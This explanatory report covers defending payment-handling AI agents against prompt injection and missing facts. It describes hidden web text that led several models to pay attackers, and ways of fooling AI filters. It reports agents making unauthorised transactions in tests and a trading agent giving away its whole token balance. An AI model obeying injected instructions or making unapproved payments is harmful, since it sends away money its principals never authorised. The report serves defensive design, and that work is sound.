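Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes the first site as fake documentation for programming software. Hidden text presented a $3 payment as a routine step for getting a licence key and fixing an error. The attacker repeated the claim in the structured metadata that search engines use, and some agents may trust that metadata more than the rest of the page. The visible page offered human programmers the same useless key. Ten code repositories linked to this and similar sites. The attacker presumably chose $3 partly because few companies would make an employee get approval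 for such a small purchase.

Zscaler then built an agent with web browsing and payment tools, gave it no spending limit and no real money, and ran it on 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Stronger models are now available, but companies often give routine work to cheap ones.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text describing it as the official address. Of the 26 models, one accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and another when it appeared alone. No model accepted it when the researchers also supplied the real DeBank site. This supports checking any document against a record that the company already holds.

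The campaigns are good evidence that criminals are trying to trick agents into making payments, but it isn't clear that any agent outside the tests lost money. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* mentions financial losses, again in an AI-generated summary, but Zscaler doesn't report a confirmed victim. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests they may come from earlier attacks.

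### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan maintains the most useful shared test, which it built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. It collected attacks from public competitions, kept about 1,800 that worked against several models, and runs them in scenarios that include data theft and unintended payments. Attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with a single try and in 1.0% with 15 tries. With 15 tries, they succeeded in 4.8% of cases against Claude Opus 5, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% against most of the other companies' models that Anthropic lists.

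OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% within 15 tries for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so small gaps between their models mean little. In OpenAI's own automated tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better, resisting 99.79% of injections from third-party content. Both results can be correct, because they come from different attacks and the Gray Swan figure allows 15 tries. But a buyer who saw only the 99.79% figure would probably overestimate the model's resistance to attack.

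The attacks in these benchmarks don't adapt to the model, so Anthropic also publishes results for an automated attacker called Shade, which Gray Swan trained on earlier Claude models using the same scenarios as the test. The table shows how two models did with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. Instead of Shade, the web browsing test used attacks developed against an older model.

| Test | Tries per scenario | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
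|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts; 11 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 | 18.21%; 40 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 0%; 0 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the system they want to attack and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is fair, but a former supplier might know a lot about how a company handles its invoices, and sending another email is free. None of these tests involves paying suppliers, so a company can't take any number in the table as its own risk. The table does show that the same model can look nearly invulnerable or quite weak depending on the attacker and the setting.

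Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard against cyber misuse, which sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Against the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful injection was among them, and none occurred in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that chose a model for its resistance to injection may therefore be getting many of its answers from a different one.

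Newer models aren't always better at blocking prompt injections, either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking them, and pointed to comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. All the figures above are for models from September or earlier. Anthropic has since released another version, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

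### Why a low average rate is not enough

Suppose an injection succeeds 0.5% of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 200 attempts then has a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 63%. The attacker could make that many attempts by sending the payments agent ten invoices each working day for four weeks, and these could be only half a percent of its mail.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Anthropic's figures don't fit it. With safeguards on, the original coding attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts against Opus 5. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 200 attempts would break a given scenario about 54% of the time, so about 22 of the 40 scenarios would break, but only 11 did. The attacker's roughly 31 successes in 8,000 attempts were all in those 11 scenarios, where it succeeded about 1.4% of the time.

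Older results support the same conclusion. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be almost 100%.

So the formula overstates the risk for a typical scenario and understates it for a weak one. This isn't very reassuring, since the company doesn't know which kind it has, and an attacker can find out by trying. Attackers also learn from their failures and can reuse a message that works.

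### Filters and training

The defences that produced these numbers are mostly training and filters. In adversarial training, an automated attacker writes injections and the developer trains the model to ignore them while finishing the legitimate task. OpenAI does this with a system called GPT-Red. A filter separately checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, check the results of tool calls for injected instructions before the model acts on those results. In some products, another filter checks the model's output and blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both filters.

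These defences are worth having. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes reduced the success rate of attempts on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, and the company using the model doesn't have to redesign anything. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an attacker can also fool a filter that relies on an AI model. In their example, a customer service chatbot's filter makes one yes-or-no decision about each message. An attacker can put a permitted question and a forbidden one in the same message, and the filter may let both through.

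The agent completes fewer tasks when a filter raises false alarms. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of the payments agent's legitimate invoices, 20 a day will go to a clerk. A stricter filter stops more attacks but also more legitimate invoices, and the company has to measure that trade-off on its own mail.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any consequential action. They use the software around the model to limit what it can do if it is fooled, rather than trying to make the model itself immune.

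In the simplest version, the payments agent commits to a plan before opening the email. It will read the invoice, find the order, compare the bank details, and then either pay or hold the payment. An injection in the invoice can't add a step that sends the supplier file to a stranger. But it can still change the details of a permitted step, including the most important detail of a payment, the account number.

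A stronger version, proposed by the programmer Simon Willison in 2023, uses two models. A quarantined model reads the invoice but has no tools. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives the invoice's text. When the quarantined model finds the account number, ordinary software stores it under a name such as ACCOUNT_1. The privileged model can then request a payment to ACCOUNT_1, and the software fills in the number only when it calls the payment tool. Hidden text in the invoice therefore never reaches the model that could act on it, although it could still make the quarantined model give the software the wrong number.

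Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such design patterns. Here is how each might apply to the payments agent.

| Pattern | What the agent does | What an attacker can still do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Get it to pick the wrong permitted action | Any request that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its steps before reading the invoice | Change an amount or account number | Steps that depend on what the invoice contains |
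| Map-reduce | Uses a separate model for each attachment, which may return only a number or a yes or no | Get that one attachment misread | Work that doesn't split into separate documents |
| Dual LLM | Plans with one model and reads with another that has no tools | Supply a false value | Plans that depend on the invoice's wording |
| Code, then execute | Writes a short program, which then handles the invoice | Change the data that the program handles | Jobs that nobody can specify in advance |
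| Context minimisation | Turns a supplier's question into a database query, then deletes the question before replying | Influence the query | Replies that depend on how the supplier put the question |

The patterns can be combined, and how much they limit an agent depends on its job. For an assistant that handles email and calendars, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss from planning in advance, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a stranger has written. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if it can't read the results of its queries, it can't tell whether they answer the question or whether it should run another. The paper describes these losses without measuring them as a percentage of tasks completed, so a company would have to run its own invoices through both designs and count how many each handles correctly.

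These restrictions work unusually well for invoice processing because nearly every invoice goes through the same steps. They would be much more limiting for an agent asked to "sort out whatever is in the mailbox".

### Tracking where each value came from

None of these designs stops an attacker from supplying a false account number. To prevent that, the software has to track where the number came from. CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines such tracking with the code-then-execute pattern. The model writes its plan as a program, and ordinary software checks each tool call against a policy that depends on where the data came from.

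For the payments agent, it could work like this:

1. The software labels every value with its source. An account number from an attachment carries the label "email", and one from the company's records carries the label "supplier file".
2. When the program combines values, the result keeps the labels of everything that went into it. A summary of an email is still partly email.
3. Before each payment, the software checks the labels. The company's policy might be that the account number must come from the supplier file, and that the amount can't exceed the one on the purchase order.
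4. If a value fails the check, the software refuses the payment and passes the invoice to a person.

If an injection gets the model to use a thief's account number, that number still carries the email label, so the payment fails. The agent must also keep the labels when it saves data. If it copies the thief's number from an email into the supplier file without the label, the number will look trustworthy the next day. In the Grok case, the translated order would have kept a label showing that it came from a stranger's post.

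*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a later assessment of the framework for business use, points out that CaMeL treats the LLM as a black box, so a company can use it with models whose internals are hidden. CaMeL also doesn't depend on recognising suspicious phrases, so new wording is less of a threat. The paper's main technical criticism is that the model writes programs in a restricted form of Python, and some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. The paper argues for a language with stricter rules.

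How much a policy reduces the number of completed tasks depends on how often legitimate work breaks it. In the example, one invoice in 200 has new bank details, so the rule about account numbers stops ten invoices a day. If a clerk needs ten minutes to phone each supplier, the checks take 100 minutes a day. The staged plan for the payments agent already sends those invoices to a person, so this rule adds almost no work. Writing a policy for every tool and keeping it up to date will probably take more effort. A policy that is too strict will hold up legitimate invoices, and staff tired of the delays will ask for exceptions.

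### Never combining three powers without review

A company that can't build any of this can still require someone to review the outside actions of any agent that can also read untrusted input and reach sensitive data or systems. An agent that reads only the company's own records gives outsiders no place to insert malicious instructions. If it can't reach anything sensitive, an attacker has little to steal or misuse through it. If it can't act outside the company, any damage stays inside, where staff have a better chance of repairing it.

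The payments agent has all three powers by design, but the company can divide the job. One agent reads the mail and fills in a form with a supplier number, an order number and an amount. A conventional program compares the form with the records, and a separate payment service sends the money. The form must have fixed fields, since a box for free-text comments would let an injection pass from the agent that reads the mail to the next agent. Where the company can't divide the job, a person has to approve the outward action.

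"Outward" should include messages to coworkers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against treating internal email as safe, because an injection could make the agent ask a coworker to approve something dangerous, and the request would come from a familiar sender.

Even reviewers with time to check carefully can't see data that an attacker has encoded in non-printing characters. It helps if the approval screen shows the account number from the supplier file next to the one the agent wants to pay. The agent's own summary is less useful because the same injection may have influenced it.

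The software must also hold the payment until the approval arrives. OpenAI tested whether models would cause harm in realistic office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests. Adding the policy to its instructions reduced this to 4.3%. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the figure from 38.0% to 7.4%. Written instructions help, but a company that wants approval every time needs a payment tool that blocks unapproved payments.

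### The false invoice that contains no instruction

All these defences concern instructions in the wrong place or values from the wrong source. A thief can avoid both by sending an ordinary invoice for work that nobody did. It contains no hidden text for a filter to find and no instructions to change the agent's plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this in their invoice example. With the map-reduce pattern, the most an attacker can do with a malicious file is get it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by sending an actual invoice.

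Tracking sources helps only if the policy requires evidence that an attacker can't write. If the agent may pay any known supplier on receipt of an invoice, a dishonest supplier can deliver 100 pallets and bill for 120. Every source label will still be accurate, because the amount came from the supplier's invoice and the account number came from the supplier file. If the policy also requires a matching delivery record, comparing it with the invoice will expose the 20 undelivered pallets, provided that the warehouse counted the delivery.

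The trusted records can also be wrong, and a label shows only where a value came from, not whether it is true. For example, an agent checking a benefit claim may receive a forged payslip from the applicant. The agent can correctly record that the income figure came from the applicant, but only the employer or the tax office can confirm it.

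## Detecting when the agent lacks the facts to act

An agent can lose money without anyone deceiving it. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger all 52 million of its tokens in one cryptocurrency because a crash had cut it off from its only record of owning them.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, which the agent's creator, Nik Pash, published under the name pashpashpash, describes what happened. Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, a social media account and access to trading services. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged from it online.

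The loss happened in four steps:

1. The agent made a tool call with a name of more than 200 characters, which the model's provider didn't accept. The faulty call stayed in the conversation record, so the provider rejected every later request as well, and Pash had to start a new session.
2. The agent's software saves important facts to disk before it shortens a long conversation. A crash doesn't trigger that step, and the agent had never written the wallet's contents to a file.
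3. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that it already held 52 million of them.
4. A stranger asked for 4 SOL, about $320, for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens and only then read its balance. It took the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

Pash puts the loss at about $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000, but reports that the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for only about $40,000, probably because there weren't enough buyers. The agent would presumably have had the same trouble, so $40,000 is a better estimate of what it could have raised in a quick sale.

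OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, another database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the transfer to a misread request. Pash's explanation fits the facts better because the agent sent its entire balance. A misread request or a misplaced decimal point would more likely have produced a different amount.

### Checking the state of things before acting

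Three simple checks could have prevented the transfer. At the reported value, $300 would have bought roughly 36,000 tokens.

| Check | What it would have shown | The same check for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the balance before and after the purchase | The balance rose by about 36,000 tokens, not 52 million | If the connection drops during a payment, ask the bank whether the money went before trying again |
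| Compare the amount with the request | $441,000 is about 1,400 times the $320 requested | Compare the payment with the purchase order |
| After a restart, reconcile the records before acting | The wallet held 52 million tokens that the new session had no record of | Match the agent's list of payments against the bank's before sending more |

These checks belong in conventional software outside the model. Pash writes that he missed the problem even though he knew how session resets work, and a model that has just lost its memory is unlikely to remember to check.

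Reconciliation needs a record that survives the crash. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a journal of every action, tool call and change of state. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent but doesn't test it. A journal isn't enough by itself. Lobstar Wilde's old transcripts survived, but the agent read them without working out what was in the wallet. A program has to compare the journal with the bank's or the blockchain's figures, and block all payments until it has finished. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as a payment still in transit. In those cases, the company can hold the invoices of the supplier involved and let the others through.

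The company can use the same approach for missing facts in general by listing, for each action, the facts the agent must have, where each must come from and how old it may be. To pay an invoice, the agent might need an open order, a delivery record no more than a day old, and a search showing that nobody has already paid it. The software should also distinguish "unknown" from "zero", so that it doesn't report that no pallets arrived when the warehouse hasn't logged a delivery.

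A list like this only covers gaps that somebody thought of in advance. For the rest, the company needs some way to measure doubt.

### How well models judge their own answers

The easiest measure is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven models with six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

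Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern the average doesn't show. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was within a set margin. When the margin was one year, they gave an average chance of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. One explanation is that the models' confidence is noisy and changes too little with difficulty. If the payments agent states 95% confidence, that figure is probably least reliable on unusual invoices, where the company most needs it.

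Agents can do much worse, because they must judge a long series of actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5, and estimates that rank every success above every failure score 1.

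| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | AUROC after the work | AUROC before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Oddly, the estimates were slightly better at ranking when the reviewer hadn't seen the solution. The difference could be chance, since there were only 100 tasks, but it appeared for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer more confident and less attentive to how hard the task is.

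Asking the agent partway through how confident it was didn't help much. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded. Stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have ended many attempts that went on to succeed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. The standard measure here is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Looking for bugs cut this error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, at a little over twice the cost.

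For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the original estimates to match past results worked far better, with an error of 0.01. But rescaling can't improve how the estimates rank tasks. If a model gives every task a 35% chance of success and 35% succeed, its estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help a company decide which tasks to check. The company therefore has to measure both calibration and ranking.

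These three models are about a year old, and newer ones succeed more often, which by itself narrows the gap. But if the pattern found by Michael and colleagues holds, models will still be overconfident on whatever tasks remain hard.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more positive result for ranking. Agents' stated confidence was useful for ordering cases, though consistently too high to read as a probability without recalibration. The paper also cites a survey that observed stated confidence becoming more inflated as an agent's context grows, which is a reason to recalibrate on jobs as long as the real ones.

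### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Developers can also train for calibration directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence *c* at every step of a task and rewarded it according to the eventual outcome *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

Under this rule, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true probability of success. Suppose that probability is 70%. If it reports 70%, its expected reward is 0.79. If it reports 95%, its expected reward drops to about 0.73, because the added penalty when it fails outweighs the gain when it succeeds.

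In a text-based household game, training that included this kind of reward cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Ranking in the first few steps improved less, with AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task.

Hathidara also found, using recorded games, that a simple formula based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success at least as well as the trained confidence in two of three environments. A company should run the same kind of comparison. If "new supplier or amount over £5,000" predicts the payments agent's errors as well as its stated confidence does, the company should use that rule, because a fraudster's wording can't affect it.

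### Repeated answers, independent records and unfamiliar cases

The company can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, instead of asking it how sure it is. If the agent pays an invoice in 12 runs out of 20 and holds it in the other 8, a person should review the invoice. This method detects randomness in the model's output and some kinds of ambiguity, but not a fact that is missing from every run. Lobstar Wilde would probably have sent the 52 million tokens in all 20 runs, because it would have read the same balance with the same gap in its memory each time.

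In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked the same question of a language model that planned a robot's actions. In some scenes, the model never chose the correct action in 20 tries. Asking 20 times also takes 20 times the computing, or 40,000 runs a day for the payments agent.

Using different models is only a partial solution, because agreement between them is weak evidence if they all make the same optimistic mistake. In the coding experiment, when the three models made predictions before the work, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they had to look for problems as reviewers, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

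Agreement between two records is better evidence when the records are independent. Suppose the order system and the warehouse system each have the wrong quantity for 2% of invoices. If the errors are independent, both systems are wrong on only 0.04% of invoices, or fewer than one a day, and even then their quantities would usually differ. But if the warehouse software copies its quantities from the order, the two will match on all 40 faulty invoices a day. So the company has to find out who first entered each figure.

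Finally, software can test whether a case resembles anything the agent has handled before. The simplest test flags a new currency, language or supplier. A more general test turns each document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar numbers, and measures how far a new invoice is from the nearest past ones. As with a filter for injections, a stricter limit on that distance sends more ordinary invoices to the clerks.

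An agent can handle an unfamiliar case correctly and still get a familiar one wrong. The request that cost Lobstar Wilde its tokens looked just like the ones it had handled before.

### Setting the cut-off from past cases

Whichever measure the company chooses, it has to decide how much doubt is too much. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets this cut-off from past cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one.

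Suppose the payments agent chooses among four decisions: pay, hold because the delivery record is missing, hold as a possible duplicate, or reject. The company wants the agent's shortlist to include the correct decision at least 99% of the time.

1. Clerks establish the correct decision for 999 past invoices that played no part in building the agent.
2. For each invoice, the software computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct decision. A high score means that the model did badly.
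3. The software sorts the scores and takes the 990th smallest as the cut-off. In general, with *n* cases and a target error rate α, it takes the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.
4. For a new invoice, the software shortlists every decision whose score is at or below the cut-off.
5. If the shortlist contains exactly one decision, the agent carries it out. Otherwise it asks a clerk.

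Say the 990th score is 0.93. The shortlist then includes every decision to which the model gives a probability of at least 7%. An invoice with 96% on "pay" and 4% spread over the rest has a shortlist of one, so the agent pays it. An invoice with 85% on "pay" and 12% on "possible duplicate" has a shortlist of two, so the agent asks.

To prove this, we can add the new invoice's score to the 999 old ones and sort all 1,000. If the new invoice comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has a 99% chance of landing in the first 990, in which case it is no higher than the cut-off and the correct decision is on the shortlist. Ties can only raise this probability.

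The argument holds even if the model is poor. But if the model's probabilities are close to noise, the cut-off will be so loose that most shortlists contain several decisions, and the agent will ask about nearly everything.

### What the 99% does and doesn't cover

The guarantee is an average over all invoices. At 2,000 a day, it allows about 20 for which the correct decision isn't on the shortlist.

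More than 1% of the payments the agent makes alone could be wrong. Suppose the agent acts alone on 1,600 invoices and asks about 400. In the worst case, all 20 failures are among the 1,600, an error rate of 1.25%. If the agent acts alone on only 200, the same 20 failures could make up 10% of the payments it makes alone. The company should therefore measure the error rate for these payments separately.

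A good average can hide failures in a small group, such as foreign-currency invoices, which arrive at ten a day. The company can calibrate a separate cut-off for each group, but a 1% target needs at least 99 past cases per group, and with exactly 99 the cut-off is the worst score among them. Collecting 99 foreign-currency invoices would take ten working days, and collecting 999 would take about 100.

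The true coverage (the share of invoices whose shortlist contains the correct decision) also depends on which past cases the company happens to use. With 999 cases, it typically differs from 99% by about 0.3 percentage points. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues chose a stricter cut-off, so that their guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

### How the guarantee fails

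The proof depends on the new case being like the old ones in a specific sense, called exchangeability. Roughly, this means that the order of the cases, old and new together, carries no information. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that independent cases from one unchanging source are exchangeable, though exchangeability requires slightly less than that.

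Fraudsters violate this assumption because they choose what to send, so the 999 old invoices can't be used to estimate how often theirs will fool the model. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that misleading material in a model's context could reduce coverage from 90% to 74%, even when the questions stayed the same.

Changes in the business or the economy can do the same. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee calibrated conventional machine-learning models to 90% coverage on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on later data. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on the most robust task and by 77 points on the worst, predicting payment terms. Standard tests for changed data flagged all eight tasks, so they couldn't show which models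 were about to fail. Heavy reliance on a single input, such as a transaction number that never recurs, tended to predict failure, but this held mainly for one family of models and doesn't carry over directly to LLMs.

A model can lose coverage on the same questions if someone changes its settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the numerical precision, which operators often lower to save memory. They tested eight small models on a difficult multiple-choice exam with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration, but averaged 63.9% when they didn't, and was 50.8% in the worst case. On other tests, coverage sometimes changed little and occasionally rose, so a company can't apply a standard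 correction.

This is a serious problem for anyone who rents a model, since the supplier may change such settings to handle more traffic. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting that might occur and using the loosest cut-off. That restores the guarantee for those settings, but the agent will ask more questions.

If the only change is in the mix of subjects, the company may be able to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) improved coverage this way on a general-knowledge test. The method needs comparable past cases, so it can't help with a type of invoice the company has never received.

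After the model changes, recalibrating the cut-off requires a random sample of invoices, including ones the agent handled alone. If clerks label only the invoices the agent asks about, the calibration cases will be unusually hard, and the cut-off will no longer match the agent's ordinary work.

### From robots that ask for help to software agents

The best-known early use of conformal prediction with a language model was KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues built at Princeton and Google DeepMind in 2023. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The model writes four possible actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If only one option passes the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

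This turns a guarantee about shortlists into one about completed tasks. When the shortlist has several options, the person picks the correct one, so the robot should fail only when the correct option is missing from it. The argument assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can physically do what it has chosen.

For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole jobs and scored each job by its worst step. This keeps errors from compounding, as they would if every step had its own 1% error allowance, and it would suit the payments agent, which takes six steps per invoice.

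In a food-sorting experiment with a real robot arm and a 75% success target, KnowNo completed 74% of tasks, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked for help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. When the researchers swapped in GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of content, the system still met its planning target because calibration made it ask more often, leaving most of the work to a person.

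Later work has applied the method to software agents, with the same trade-off. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) used it on groups of models that discuss a question, which can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. The shortlist often still contained the correct answer alongside the wrong one, so the system passed the question to a person. However, it resolved only 6.2% of law questions by itself.

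Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, adapted the idea for agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each tap before it happens. The user sets a budget for harmful actions, and the software finds the loosest cut-off for which

(harmful past actions below the cut-off + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ budget.

With 999 past actions and a 1% budget, at most nine harmful actions may fall below the cut-off. Feng and colleagues say this means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. The share of harmful actions among those it carries out can therefore exceed 1%, as with the payments agent's shortlists.

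In tests on harmful phone tasks, CORA handled 79.8% correctly, compared with 54.6% for the best unprotected agent. CORA intervened unnecessarily in 19.2% of cases on those tasks and in 0.4% on harmless ones. However, its harmful-action rate was 4.4%, higher than the 3.6% of AutoGLM, an unprotected agent. On a second benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases but raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones.

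Two newer methods change what the budget measures. *G-CARB* (2026) limits the harm that accumulates over a whole run. *CASEL* (2026) weighs the risk of each tool call by its consequences, so the same amount of doubt could stop a £50,000 payment but allow a £50 one.

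## Rules for choosing a cautious action

An agent that can measure its uncertainty still needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose a known supplier sends the company's payments agent an invoice for £4,000 with new bank details. The agent can pay at once. It can pass the invoice to a clerk, who phones the supplier on the number already on file, at a cost of £10. Or it can wait for more evidence and lose an £80 discount for prompt payment.

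Figures from other companies suggest that 0.1% of such changes are fraudulent. But this company has checked only 60 of its own changes and found no fraud, so by the 3/*n* rule any rate up to about 5% is still plausible.

| Action | Expected cost if 0.1% are fraudulent | Expected cost if 5% are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now | £4 | £200 |
| Ask the clerk | £10 | £10 |
| Wait | £80 | £80 |

Asking is cheaper than paying when the fraud probability *p* is above 0.25%, because *p* × £4,000 then exceeds £10. The best estimate of *p* is below 0.25% and the worst plausible estimate is far above it, so the decision depends on which estimate the company uses.

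### When a question is worth £10

The threshold assumes that the phone call exposes every fraud. If it exposes only a share *r* of them, the agent should ask when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*,

where *L* is the loss from a fraudulent payment and *c* is the cost of asking. If the clerk catches 80% of frauds, the threshold rises to 0.31%. If the clerk approves nearly everything and catches one fraud in twenty, it rises to 5%, and asking is barely worth £10 even on the worst plausible estimate.

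The loss can also be larger than the invoice. If the agent copies the thief's account number into the supplier file and pays two more £4,000 invoices before the real supplier complains, *L* is £12,000. With a perfect check, the threshold falls to 0.08%.

An expected value should average over every fraud rate the company thinks possible, not use only the best estimate of 0.1%. If the company gives a 5% chance to the higher rate and a 95% chance to the lower one, the average is about 0.35%, and the agent should ask. The break-even chance of the higher rate is just over 3%. So part of the case for special cautious rules comes from a mistake in the ordinary calculation, which left out the company's doubt about its own estimate.

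If the company can't estimate even roughly how likely the higher rate is, it can compare the two possible mistakes. On average, asking wastes £6 if the true rate is 0.1%, while paying wastes £190 if the true rate is 5%.

The agent should not ask about every invoice. Asking about all 2,000 would cost £20,000 a day, whereas asking only about the ten with new bank details costs £100. For an ordinary £600 invoice, asking is worthwhile only if the probability of fraud is above 1.7%. If no clerk is free before the discount expires, the agent must either pay or wait, and waiting is better only if the probability of fraud is above 2%.

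### Large losses at known odds

In an expected-value calculation, a certain loss of £4 is equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £4,000. A company that worries more about the large loss can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is common in banking and investment. It is the average loss across the worst outcomes, for example the worst 1%. Formally, for a loss *L* and a level α such as 99%, it is the smallest value that

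*z* + E[max(*L* − *z*, 0)] / (1 − α)

can take for any cut-off *z*, where E means the expected value.

If an agent pays 100,000 invoices like the one above without asking, the worst 1% are 1,000 invoices. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, these include all 100 frauds and 900 invoices that cost nothing extra, so their average loss is £400. Asking always costs £10, so an agent that minimises CVaR at the 99% level asks. It would stop asking only if the fraud rate was below 0.0025%, a hundredth of the usual threshold.

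The result also depends on whether the company treats a single invoice or a whole year of invoices as one outcome. It receives about 2,500 changed bank details a year. If each came with a £4,000 invoice and the agent paid them all unchecked, fraud would cost £10,000 in an average year and about £30,000 on average in the worst 1% of years. Asking costs £25,000 every year. Asking therefore still has the lower CVaR, but only narrowly, because the losses partly average out over a year. The company's survival depends on its total losses, so the longer period is usually better.

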